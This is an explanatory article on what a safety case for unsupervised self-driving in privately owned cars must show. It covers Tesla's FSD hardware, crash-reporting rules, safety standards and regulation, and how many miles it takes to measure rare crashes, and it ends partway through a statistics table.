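# The safety case for unsupervised self-driving in consumer cars

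## What driving without supervision means in a car people own

Unsupervised driving means the car does all the driving and nobody inside has to watch the road. Robotaxi companies already carry passengers this way in parts of some cities. Several carmakers want to sell the same ability to private buyers, and Tesla has gone furthest by promising it to people who already own its cars. Those owners can now use Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road while a human driver watches and stays responsible. Before that driver can stop watching, somebody has to show that the car is safe enough without supervision. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case. Most of the vocabulary of safety cases comes from a single technical standard.

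### The levels divide responsibility

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, defines six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5). The levels cover only systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car that has it can still be Level 0.

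A car's automation level describes who is responsible for the driving, not how skilled the system is. Tesla makes this point in its *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of safety data it assembled for European regulators when it sought exemptions from rules its system did not fit. "The level is fundamentally a delineation of responsibility," Tesla writes, citing the standard's remark that the levels imply no order of merit or sophistication. Tesla has an interest in this reading, since "Level 2" makes its product sound modest, but the reading is correct. A shuttle that drives itself only around a military base, an example from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, is at Level 4, while a Tesla that merges onto motorways and negotiates city roundabouts is at Level 2 because its driver has to supervise.

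Turning a Level 2 system into a Level 4 system therefore takes more than better driving. The maker has to take a job away from the driver and then show that something else does it. The same dashboard shows how much that job matters. On it, Tesla objects to judging FSD (Supervised) on its manoeuvres alone, arguing that its safety also depends on driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over. That is a fair defence of a supervised product, but it also means that the product's safety record reflects the software and the human together, whereas an unsupervised car would have only the software.

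### A dead traffic light in fog

An example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. A car is heading home one evening in thickening fog, and the traffic lights at the next junction have lost power.

The *driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it. SAE International calls the watching and reacting *object and event detection and response*. At a foggy intersection where the traffic lights are out, the driving task means seeing that the lights are dark, working out that cross traffic has no signal either, spotting a pedestrian in the fog, then stopping and taking a turn. SAE's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition, excludes choices about whether, when and where to go from the driving task, so deciding whether to travel in fog is not part of it. The *operational design domain* is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions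 in which the maker designed the system to drive, and it may include or exclude fog. *Fallback* is whatever takes over when the system fails or leaves that domain, and a *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state the car must reach when it cannot safely go on.

At Level 2 the software may well brake for the dark junction, but the design does not depend on it. SAE assigns a Level 2 system only the limited detection it needs to control the car's motion, and the driver does the rest. The driver is the fallback throughout the trip. If the cameras miss the dead light, the driver must see it and brake. If the fog is too thick for the cameras, the driver must notice that too, possibly with no warning. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, gives a good test, which is that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

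At Level 3 the person behind the wheel may look at a phone. If the domain covers junctions like this one, the software must deal with the dead light unaided. The fog is harder to handle. If the maker has limited the system to visibility above 100 metres, the software must detect that visibility is dropping towards that limit and alert the person, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, in time. Under the division of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the system keeps driving for "an appropriate time" after the alert and then disengages, and the person either drives on or decides how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The length of that time matters a great deal, because someone who needs ten seconds to look up and take in the scene covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h, further than anyone can see in that fog. The software must drive that distance competently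 in conditions at the limit of what its makers planned for.

At Level 4 the car cannot rely on alerting its owner, who may be asleep. If its operating domain includes fog and dead traffic signals, it takes its turn at the junction and carries on. Otherwise, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Stopping in its lane in fog risks a collision from behind, and stopping in the junction is worse. To pull into a side street beforehand, the software has to recognise the problem while the car can still reach one. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors in April 2026 that a robotaxi should not get stuck "blocking intersections", according to Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He listed this among "scaling issues", which he set apart from safety, although the two are hard to separate in fog.

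### Tesla's cameras, network and computers

FSD (Supervised) uses eight cameras to cover 360 degrees around the car. Motion sensors and GPS help locate the car, while a cabin camera and a torque sensor monitor the driver. Tesla describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. It calls the approach end-to-end, which in driving usually means that the system turns camera images into a driving path with few or no hand-written rules in between. Tesla told European regulators that this made the system incompatible with traditional "rules-based, deterministic" regulation. It also affects any safety case, because engineers cannot look up the rule for dead traffic lights in the program. They have to establish from the system's behaviour what the network does at one, and then ask how far that holds for junctions they never tried.

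The driver monitoring can stop the car, much as a Level 4 fallback would, but it responds to a lapse by the driver. When a driver stays inattentive, warnings escalate to a "Take Over Immediately" alert, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a complete stop. A Level 4 fallback has to work when the software makes the mistake, for instance when the network misjudges the fog and nothing in the cabin looks wrong.

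Which Tesla a person owns matters too. The company has fitted several generations of driving computer, and most of the present argument concerns two of them. Hardware 3 went into cars from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Its successor is called either Hardware 4 or AI4. For years Tesla sold the product to owners of the older cars as "Full Self-Driving Capability". It added the word "Supervised" only in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping through your commute*.

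On the April 2026 call, Musk conceded that Hardware 3 "does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". The reason he gave was memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processor. Hardware 3 has one-eighth the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4. The chip has to fetch a large network's learned parameters from memory repeatedly as the car drives, so bandwidth limits how large the network can be and how often it can run.

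In December Musk told shareholders that the designers had meant the gap in memory bandwidth to be threefold, and he blamed what looked like a hardware bug in a component that another company had designed. *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, compares his explanation with Tesla's published figures of 68 gigabytes per second for a Hardware 3 chip and 224 for AI4. If Hardware 3 reached only one-eighth of AI4's figure, it ran at 28 gigabytes per second, about 40% of what Tesla had stated. A computer that ran its network, say, 20 times a second could then read at most 1.4 gigabytes on each pass, against 11.2 on the newer chip. It is unclear whether the full 68 would have been enough. Tesla had earlier attributed the shortfall to self-driving needing more computing power than it expected.

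About 4 million cars carry Hardware 3. Upgrading one to Hardware 4 would mean replacing both the computer and the cameras, and Musk said that Tesla would need small factories in the big cities to do this at scale. He also offered owners who had bought FSD a discounted trade-in. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that shareholders asked in October when owners would learn whether the upgrade is free, and that Tesla skipped the question.

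Musk expects Hardware 4 to reach unsupervised driving at well above human safety. He may be right, but he acknowledged on the same call that Tesla had once expected this of Hardware 3, so his forecast alone is weak evidence. Tesla plans a revised version of Hardware 4, with double the memory and roughly 10% more computing power, for about the middle of 2027. Hardware 3 cars were due to get a "distilled" version of the newer cars' software. Because "a Tesla with FSD" could mean several different systems, a safety case has to specify the computer, cameras and software it covers.

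### How a private car differs from a robotaxi

Tesla runs its own robotaxis, at first with its ordinary Model Y and since September 2026 also with the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Much of what keeps a robotaxi safe is outside the software, so software that can drive a robotaxi safely may not be able to drive the same car safely for its owner.

A robotaxi operator chooses the streets its cars use and can leave out a bad junction or suspend service when fog is forecast, whereas people who own their cars drive wherever they like. Musk gave this as his reason for caution in April. He said that a city might have unusually complex intersections, bad road markings or difficult weather, and that Tesla would release unsupervised driving gradually, as it confirmed each area to be safe. In a private car, the software itself must therefore refuse to drive unsupervised outside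 its operating domain, even if the owner wants it to.

Under SAE's scheme, a "driver/dispatcher" has to verify that a Level 4 vehicle is ready to operate before the system takes over. A robotaxi company can employ people to clean cameras and check tyres every night, but in a private car the job falls to the owner, who may be driving on worn tyres with a bicycle rack across the rear camera. The maker cannot assume professional maintenance, so it can either build in self-checks that block the system when something is wrong or show that the car stays safe under ordinary neglect.

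A stranded robotaxi can also get help from people elsewhere. Remote support is common enough that SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes new terms for it among the main changes. Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that staff drive Cybercabs remotely when they get stuck, according to a summary of CNBC's coverage on AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* page. A private car may have no remote operator. If it stops at the foggy junction while its owner is asleep, it stays there until the owner wakes up, unless the maker has arranged something else.

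A private car usually has controls and somebody who can use them, while a Cybercab has neither. This helps when the occupant is awake and sober. But the same car may need supervision on one stretch of a trip and none on the next, and a driver can lose track of which stretch they are on, a risk robotaxi passengers never face. A privately owned Cybercab would remove both that confusion and the human fallback. Tesla said in October that the first ones might reach customers by the end of 2026, though Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use them.

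### What the US regulator collects

Manufacturers also know less about what happens to cars they have sold than to cars they operate, and this affects the main public source of crash data. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current terms, in force since June 2025, are on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page. A crash falls under the order if the automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, even if the driver took over just before impact.

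The other criteria for reporting a crash depend on the level of automation. A Level 2 crash is reportable only if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was hit. At Levels 3 to 5, which NHTSA groups together as automated driving systems, a crash is also reportable if a vehicle was towed away or there was enough property damage. A robotaxi crash that badly crumples a wing can therefore appear in the data when the same damage to a supervised Tesla would not, so the two raw counts are not directly comparable.

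The largest gap in NHTSA's crash data is mileage. Companies do not have to tell the agency how many vehicles they have built or operate, or how far those vehicles drove. Fifty crashes in one million miles therefore look the same in the files as fifty crashes in a hundred million. To calculate crash rates, researchers need to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company they are studying.

The crash counts are also incomplete. A company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice of it, as NHTSA restated in a 2026 notice about renewing the data collection. Private individuals own most Level 2 cars, and a maker whose cars transmit little data may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A maker with good telemetry will report more crashes for that reason alone, and NHTSA warns against treating the reports as statistically representative.

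Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that these details can be critical, and for a safety case they are among the most useful in the form. If a car hits something in fog at a traffic light that is out, an outsider needs to know whether its maker designed it to drive in those conditions.

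### The position in December 2026

Every Tesla that a customer drives today needs a supervising driver. FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, up 67% in a year, and was available in nine EU countries (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). Tesla has called it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October, after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla has moved its target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the second quarter of 2027, when it would be available only to owners who place their cars in Tesla's managed Robotaxi fleet, and only inside the zones where that fleet already runs (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes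 unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The plan excludes cars with Hardware 3 unless Tesla rebuilds them, and Tesla has not said when it will.

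## What a safety case for unsupervised driving has to show

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim is a statement about the car, such as "it stops at red lights". The evidence is the test results, analyses and driving records relevant to the claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough. The argument is the easiest part to neglect. A company might report that its cars passed 10,000 tests at traffic lights, but that supports the claim only if the company also explains why those lights resemble the ones customers will meet, and what went wrong in any tests the cars failed.

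Under a widely used definition from the standard UL 4600, a safety case has to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) quote this definition in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which sets out the method of their employer, the driverless taxi operator Waymo. Under that definition, a case for a robotaxi on chosen streets in Texas doesn't cover the same car when its owner takes it up a mountain road in snow.

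### Four standards

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that loses power or a brake actuator that jams. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D based on how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and *controllability*, the chance that the people involved react in time to avoid the harm. The rating determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the relevant parts.

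Removing the supervisor changes the rating. Suppose a fault stops the car from braking for a red light. The crash could kill someone, and cars meet traffic lights on most trips. The hazard is rated C if 90 to 99% of drivers would notice and brake in time, and D if nobody is watching. The same component may therefore be good enough for a supervised car but not for an unsupervised one.

ISO 21448 covers cases where a car misjudges a situation even though nothing in it is broken, for instance by taking the green arrow for the next lane as its own signal. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) divides the argument for these cases into two parts. The maker must show that the remaining risk is acceptable in the scenarios it knows about, and give grounds for confidence that unknown scenarios won't raise the risk above the acceptable level. Nobody can list unknown scenarios, so the evidence about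 them has to be indirect. Waymo looks at how fast it is still discovering new scenarios with a high potential for injury, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues. If the last million miles of testing turned up twelve such scenarios and the million before that turned up thirteen, the search is far from finished.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case, including matters outside driving such as charging, towing and maintenance. It sets no pass mark, so the maker has to justify its own, and an independent party has to assess the result. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, deals specifically with the design and testing of automated driving systems. A draft that Favarò and colleagues quoted in 2023 called for explicit acceptance criteria "for each known source of harm", which a good average crash rate alone would not meet.

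Makers can follow all four and still build very different safety cases. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main legal duty to produce a safety case will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, about eight weeks from now. It comes from a draft regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally Regulation No. 185, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules backed in June 2026. Under the formal notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the draft will be adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force in roughly a month.

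The regulation will cover Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's law-firm guide *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a maker must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, run a safety management system, and keep monitoring its cars after release. An approval authority reviews the case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a technology that nobody can test exhaustively, but how strict the rule is will depend on the officials who review the cases.

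The EU already imposes a similar duty. Its type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

The United States does not take part in the UN's type-approval system. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has much the same content as the UN's type-approval rules, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists "a valid Safety Case" among its requirements. But a country that signed up to the process only has to consider adopting such a text, and can decline in writing. In July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments stay open until July 2027. No federal rule requires Tesla to submit a safety case before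 it lets American owners stop watching the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. Its self-driving test requires that a car be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". The UK Government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for judging this, including obeying traffic law, adapting to weather and staying within the car's design limits. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS. The government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. *Automated vehicles* mentions a safety case only as something the maker supplies for type approval under the UN regulation, so the British requirement for a safety case also depends on that regulation.

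### Three meanings of "safe enough"

Engineers usually define safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and ISO 26262 treats a risk as unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the context. This definition is circular without numbers, so the maker has to set an acceptance criterion for each hazard, then a measurable target for showing that the car meets it.

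A simpler criterion is that the car should do less harm than human drivers do. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls this a positive risk balance. It calculates risk by multiplying the chance of a crash in each scenario by the harm the crash would do and by how often the scenario comes up, then adding up the results across the operational design domain. The baseline is a human driving a state-of-the-art car, a harder standard than the average car on the road, which may be fifteen years old and have no automatic braking.

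The UN regulation and the British proposals both use a third criterion, the *competent and careful human driver*. The UK Government considers this stricter than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or exhausted. It is also vaguer, and nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to start training as driving examiners. Draft UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets each maker choose an approach and explain it. The UK Government considered a numerical target but left it out, partly because no maker will have driven enough miles in Britain before authorisation to prove that it meets one.

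With invented figures for one city, it is easy to see how the criteria come apart.

| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | All | Involving a pedestrian | From a known, fixable camera fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drivers | 300 | 30 | none |
| Careful and competent drivers | 150 | 15 | none |
| Car A | 200 | 20 | none |
| Car B | 140 | 45 | none |
| Car C | 140 | 14 | 8 |

Car A has a third fewer crashes than average drivers and a third more than careful ones, so it meets the risk-balance criterion but fails the UN's. It might also pass a hazard-by-hazard review. If its maker identified 100 hazards and allowed three crashes for each, the car could have two crashes from every hazard, or 200 in total, and still meet all 100 targets.

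Car B does better than careful drivers overall but injures 50% more pedestrians than average drivers do. This shifts risk from its passengers to pedestrians. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists this kind of risk transfer, along with negligence, among the reasons why beating human drivers overall is not enough. The draft British principles would also count against car B, because under them makers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

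Car C passes every comparison with humans, but eight of its crashes come from a fault that the maker knows about and could fix. Few people would call that risk reasonable, even if the car's overall record is good.

The human baseline also has to cover the same kinds of roads as the system. Suppose drivers in the same region have 80 injury crashes per 100 million miles on motorways. A motorway-only system with 120 would be far below the 300 in the table, but it would have 50% more injury crashes than the drivers it would replace. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated* (2025) finds that an older UN rule, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, uses human performance as the baseline without tying it to the system's own operating domain.

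Favarò and colleagues argue that makers don't have to choose between total crash rates and good behaviour in single events, and the examples of the three cars support this. A safety case needs a total crash rate, a breakdown of that rate by who gets hurt, and a rule against leaving known faults in place.

### Stopping at red lights with nobody watching

Without a supervising driver, even the single claim that a car stops at red lights is much harder to support. Suppose 100,000 privately owned cars each meet 20 red lights a day, for a total of two million. Software that stops correctly 99.9% of the time would run 2,000 of them. If supervising drivers catch 99% of those errors, 20 remain. Without the drivers, the software would have to stop correctly 99.999% of the time to keep the number of errors at 20, which means making a hundredth as many as before.

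The hazard is that the car enters a junction on red while other traffic or a pedestrian is crossing. The top claim might be that, within its operational design domain and with nobody supervising, the car runs no more than one in every million red lights it encounters. The maker would have to justify that figure by comparing it with how often careful drivers run red lights. Narrower claims that engineers can test would support the top claim.

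A safety case must show, among other things, that the car recognises the traffic light that applies to it in time to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes comfortably at 3 metres per second squared travels about 7 metres before braking and another 32 while braking. It must therefore identify the light's colour from about 40 metres away, or from more than 90 metres at 80 km/h. The evidence would be recordings of thousands of signals, sorted by distance, weather, sun angle and type of lamp, with the true colour marked by people. The safety case must also explain why these recordings are representative of the roads customers use. Old lamps and temporary signals at roadworks are easy to leave out.

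The safety case also has to show that the car responds correctly once it has read the signal. The car has to decide whether to stop on amber and obey a police officer who waves it through on red. Waymo turns each traffic rule into a requirement that engineers can test, sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and compares the expected rate of violations with a target. The maker also needs to test the brakes with worn tyres, on wet roads and with a full boot, since owners will drive in those conditions.

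The camera may also be unable to read a traffic light even though nothing has broken, for example when low sun behind the light washes out the picture. ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem. The software must detect that it cannot read the light and treat it as red. But a car that does this too readily will brake at green lights, sometimes with a lorry close behind, so the tests have to count needless stops as well as missed stops.

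If the camera fails outright, ISO 26262 applies. Engineers can test this by cutting the camera's feed at different distances from the line. If the feed fails 45 metres out and the car takes a second to detect the fault, it travels 14 metres before detection and another 7 while reacting. That leaves 24 metres, so the car has to brake at 4 metres per second squared instead of 3, which is firm but manageable on a dry road. If detection takes two seconds, only about 10 metres remain, and the car has to brake at more than 9 metres per second squared. This is near the limit of what good tyres can do on dry asphalt, and in rain the car would probably slide past the line.

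After a successful stop, the car is still at the stop line with its owner asleep, and some or all of its cameras may have failed. The safety case needs a fallback, such as creeping to the kerb using any cameras that still work, and evidence that this works at busy junctions. Regulators haven't decided what to require. A British paper for the UN group in September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raises open questions about how to define the safe stopped state and what the manufacturer is responsible for afterwards.

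The last claim is that the maker would find out if its safety case was wrong. A car that fails to detect a red light won't record that it ran one, so the maker needs an independent check. For example, it could compare each car's path with a map of signals and with what other cars detected there seconds earlier, have people review a random sample, or count red-light fines. It should also decide before release what rate of violations would make it switch the feature off.

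### What the supervisor does now

Several of the supervisor's jobs pass to the car or its maker:

- The car must detect its own faults, including those that leave the picture plausible but wrong, such as a camera knocked a few degrees out of line.
- It must recognise the limits of its domain before its detections start to fail.
- It needs a second way to brake, steer, compute and power itself, because no foot is ready over the pedal if the main one fails.
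- It must reach a safe stop from wherever it happens to be, including a tunnel or the middle lane of a motorway.
- Its maker must check each software update for new mistakes before release. Today an attentive driver can catch some of what a bad update gets wrong.

A safety case that relies on redundant parts has to show that no single cause can disable both, because shared failures can make redundancy much less effective than it appears. Suppose each of two braking channels fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If just 1% of failures disable both channels, perhaps through a shared power supply, a double failure happens about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

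A software update may reduce crashes overall but make the car worse at handling one kind of junction. Waymo compares the collisions predicted for each release with those predicted for earlier releases, and also assesses particular types of interaction. A maker that updates millions of private cars would need to repeat these checks for every combination of computer and cameras on the road.

### Waymo's framework and Tesla's dashboard

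Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company might organise such a safety case. It divides hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives. Operational hazards come from running it in the real world, such as a stranger getting in.

Before each release, staff assess twelve criteria. Some concern performance, such as predicted collisions, rule-following, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and stopping where the car blocks traffic. Others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and closed the problems they found. The owner of each method reports to a steering committee. A Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release and sets conditions, including which weather to allow, how many miles the fleet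 may drive and how quickly to roll out the software. Favarò and colleagues give driving in denser fog as an example of a new capability that a company might phase in this way.

These are good questions, but Waymo has not published most of the answers. The 2025 paper leaves out the numerical targets, and the 2023 paper is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper". Waymo hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit the programme. According to a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025), the audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. That is useful, but a company can follow its procedures and still set a target too low.

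A carmaker also cannot simply copy Waymo's framework, because Waymo's case covers the whole taxi service, including remote assistance, roadside crews and depots, and most of that disappears when a customer buys the car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a closer model, the method BMW used to release its first Level 3 system to private buyers. Narrowing the conditions in which a system drives is often the easiest way to deal with a hazard. BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so BMW never had to make the red-light claim.

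Tesla's closest equivalent to such a safety case is the dashboard it built for European regulators. Tesla states there that five of its eight studies "establish the overall safety case for FSD (Supervised)", so this case covers driving with a human supervisor. Some of the evidence is about the driver. Tesla measured how often people showed signs of fatigue, and how often they had been distracted just before a lane change. In its European engineering cars, over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as a glance at a mirror, before the car crossed the lane line. That finding is reassuring about supervised driving, but it can't support a case for unsupervised driving, because nobody would be making those checks.

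The dashboard's city tests cover the red-light claim in that they include traffic lights, and Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% across all its scenario tests there. With two million red lights a day, however, the error rate must be far lower than that result can establish. As Tesla describes them, none of the eight studies tests whether the car detects a failed camera, whether it recognises the edge of its domain, whether a second brake or computer takes over, or where the car stops when the software itself is at fault. Tesla tracks collisions by quarter, which could reveal a bad update, but only after customers have driven with it. Leaving these cases out is no fault in a Level 2 application, where the driver covers them, but evidence on them is most of what an unsupervised application would have to add.

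### The objection that safety cases mislead their authors

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued since *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases can do harm, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She also objects to the effort spent on proving a finished design safe, which is the subject of a 2020 paper listed in *Nancy's White Papers*.

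One example on her side is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and found that they had created a "culture of paper safety", according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reply that some of the criticism rests on the false premise that engineers only write the case at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a danger. To counter it, Waymo has safety specialists write the case separately from the people who are responsible for the test methods, and has another internal reviewer look for bias. This should help with unintentional bias, but it does less to address commercial pressure because all of these people work for Waymo.

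An outside assessor with access to the raw results would be better, and one whose job is to argue that the car is unsafe would be better still. For the red-light claim, that means paying a team to find junctions where the car runs red lights, and publishing how many the team found and how long it searched. Tesla has missed several dates it announced for unsupervised driving, so it has more reason than most companies to want an assessor who doesn't care about the launch date.

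### Whether a learned network and cameras alone can support the case

Many engineers doubt that anyone can build a safety case around an end-to-end network like the one in FSD. Japan raised the issue in the UN group in October 2026, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. According to the paper, it is hard to see how such a system decides, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the root cause of a crash. In a conventional design, engineers can test the traffic-light detector by itself and trace a missed red light to it. An end-to-end network may have no separate detector, and retraining it to handle roundabouts better can change what it does at traffic lights.

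A safety case concerns what the car does, which anyone can measure without reading the network. But the maker also has to show that the network's success in tests carries over to situations the tests didn't include. Driving examiners, who don't inspect a learner's brain either, can take this for granted. A person who stops at twenty red lights will also stop at one with an unfamiliar housing, because people share a general understanding of what a red light is.

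Developers can still use neural networks, but the safety case then depends more on very broad testing, slow release and monitoring. There is also a stronger reason to add a separate, simpler checker that can brake for a red light by itself. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and considering amendments afterwards, so the first version of the regulation will probably have no rules written for end-to-end systems.

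The dispute over relying on cameras alone is partly about redundancy, as with brakes. Critics want to add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or radar, because these sensors fail for different reasons than cameras do and so are less likely to fail at the same time. Low sun can blind several cameras at once, while lidar supplies its own light and radar works through fog. Defenders of camera-only systems answer that people drive by sight, that roads are designed for human vision, and that extra sensors cause false alarms and conflicting readings that the software has to resolve.

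Neither lidar nor radar can detect the colour of a traffic light, so any car that relies on the light needs a camera to read it. On the red-light claim, critics often overlook this point in the defenders' favour. If the camera fails, the other sensors can help by detecting a lorry crossing the junction or by matching the surroundings to a map that shows a signal there.

Tesla's mileage does not show how safely its cars drive in particular weather or lighting, because the company acknowledges that it cannot sort its fleet-wide data by either. Its fixed-route tests record both, but only on chosen routes in six European cities. A camera-only car could still have a sound safety case if it reliably detected when its cameras couldn't see and if its operating domain excluded the conditions that blind them. It would be less useful, though, because a car that hands back control or refuses to set off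 whenever the sun is low and straight ahead will do so on many people's drive home from work.

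## How many miles it takes to measure rare crashes

The most direct way to show that a car is safe enough would be to drive it, count the crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers. This takes a few million miles for ordinary crashes, but deaths are much rarer. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). At that rate, a car driven 13,000 miles a year would average one death about every 7,000 years.

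### The rule of three

Statisticians usually model crashes as a *Poisson process*, which assumes that crashes happen at a constant average rate per mile and that one crash doesn't affect the chance of another. If the rate is λ, the probability of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−λn). A fleet with no crashes might have a low rate, or it might have a high rate and have been lucky. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would give a fleet less than a 5% chance of having no crashes. The chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

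At the 2025 death rate, n is about 272 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives 275 million, based on the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) says 10,000 cars would take six weeks.

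The 95% means that a fleet with a worse rate than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the fleet is 95% likely to be as safe as they are.

The same formula shows that a short record can't rule out a high crash rate. Tesla's robotaxis had reportedly driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" by July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The upper bound on their rate is therefore one notable incident per 127,000 miles. American drivers had one reported crash per 526,000 miles in Kalra and Paddock's data, so even if "notable" covered every such crash, the cars could still be crashing about four times as often as people.

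The human rate has also changed over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the required distance to 303 million miles. These figures include motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Excluding them would lower the human rate and raise the required distance further.

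### Confidence and power

A test that allows no deaths in 275 million miles would fail many good cars. A car as safe as a human driver would have three deaths on average over that distance, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A car 20% safer would pass 9% of the time, and even a car ten times safer would fail about one time in four. A test's *power* is the chance that a truly better car passes it. Low power is also a safety problem, because it can keep a better car off the road.

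A fairer test allows some deaths and asks whether there were clearly fewer than human drivers would have caused. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles this takes for deaths, injuries and crashes:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to match that rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
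| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that a car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

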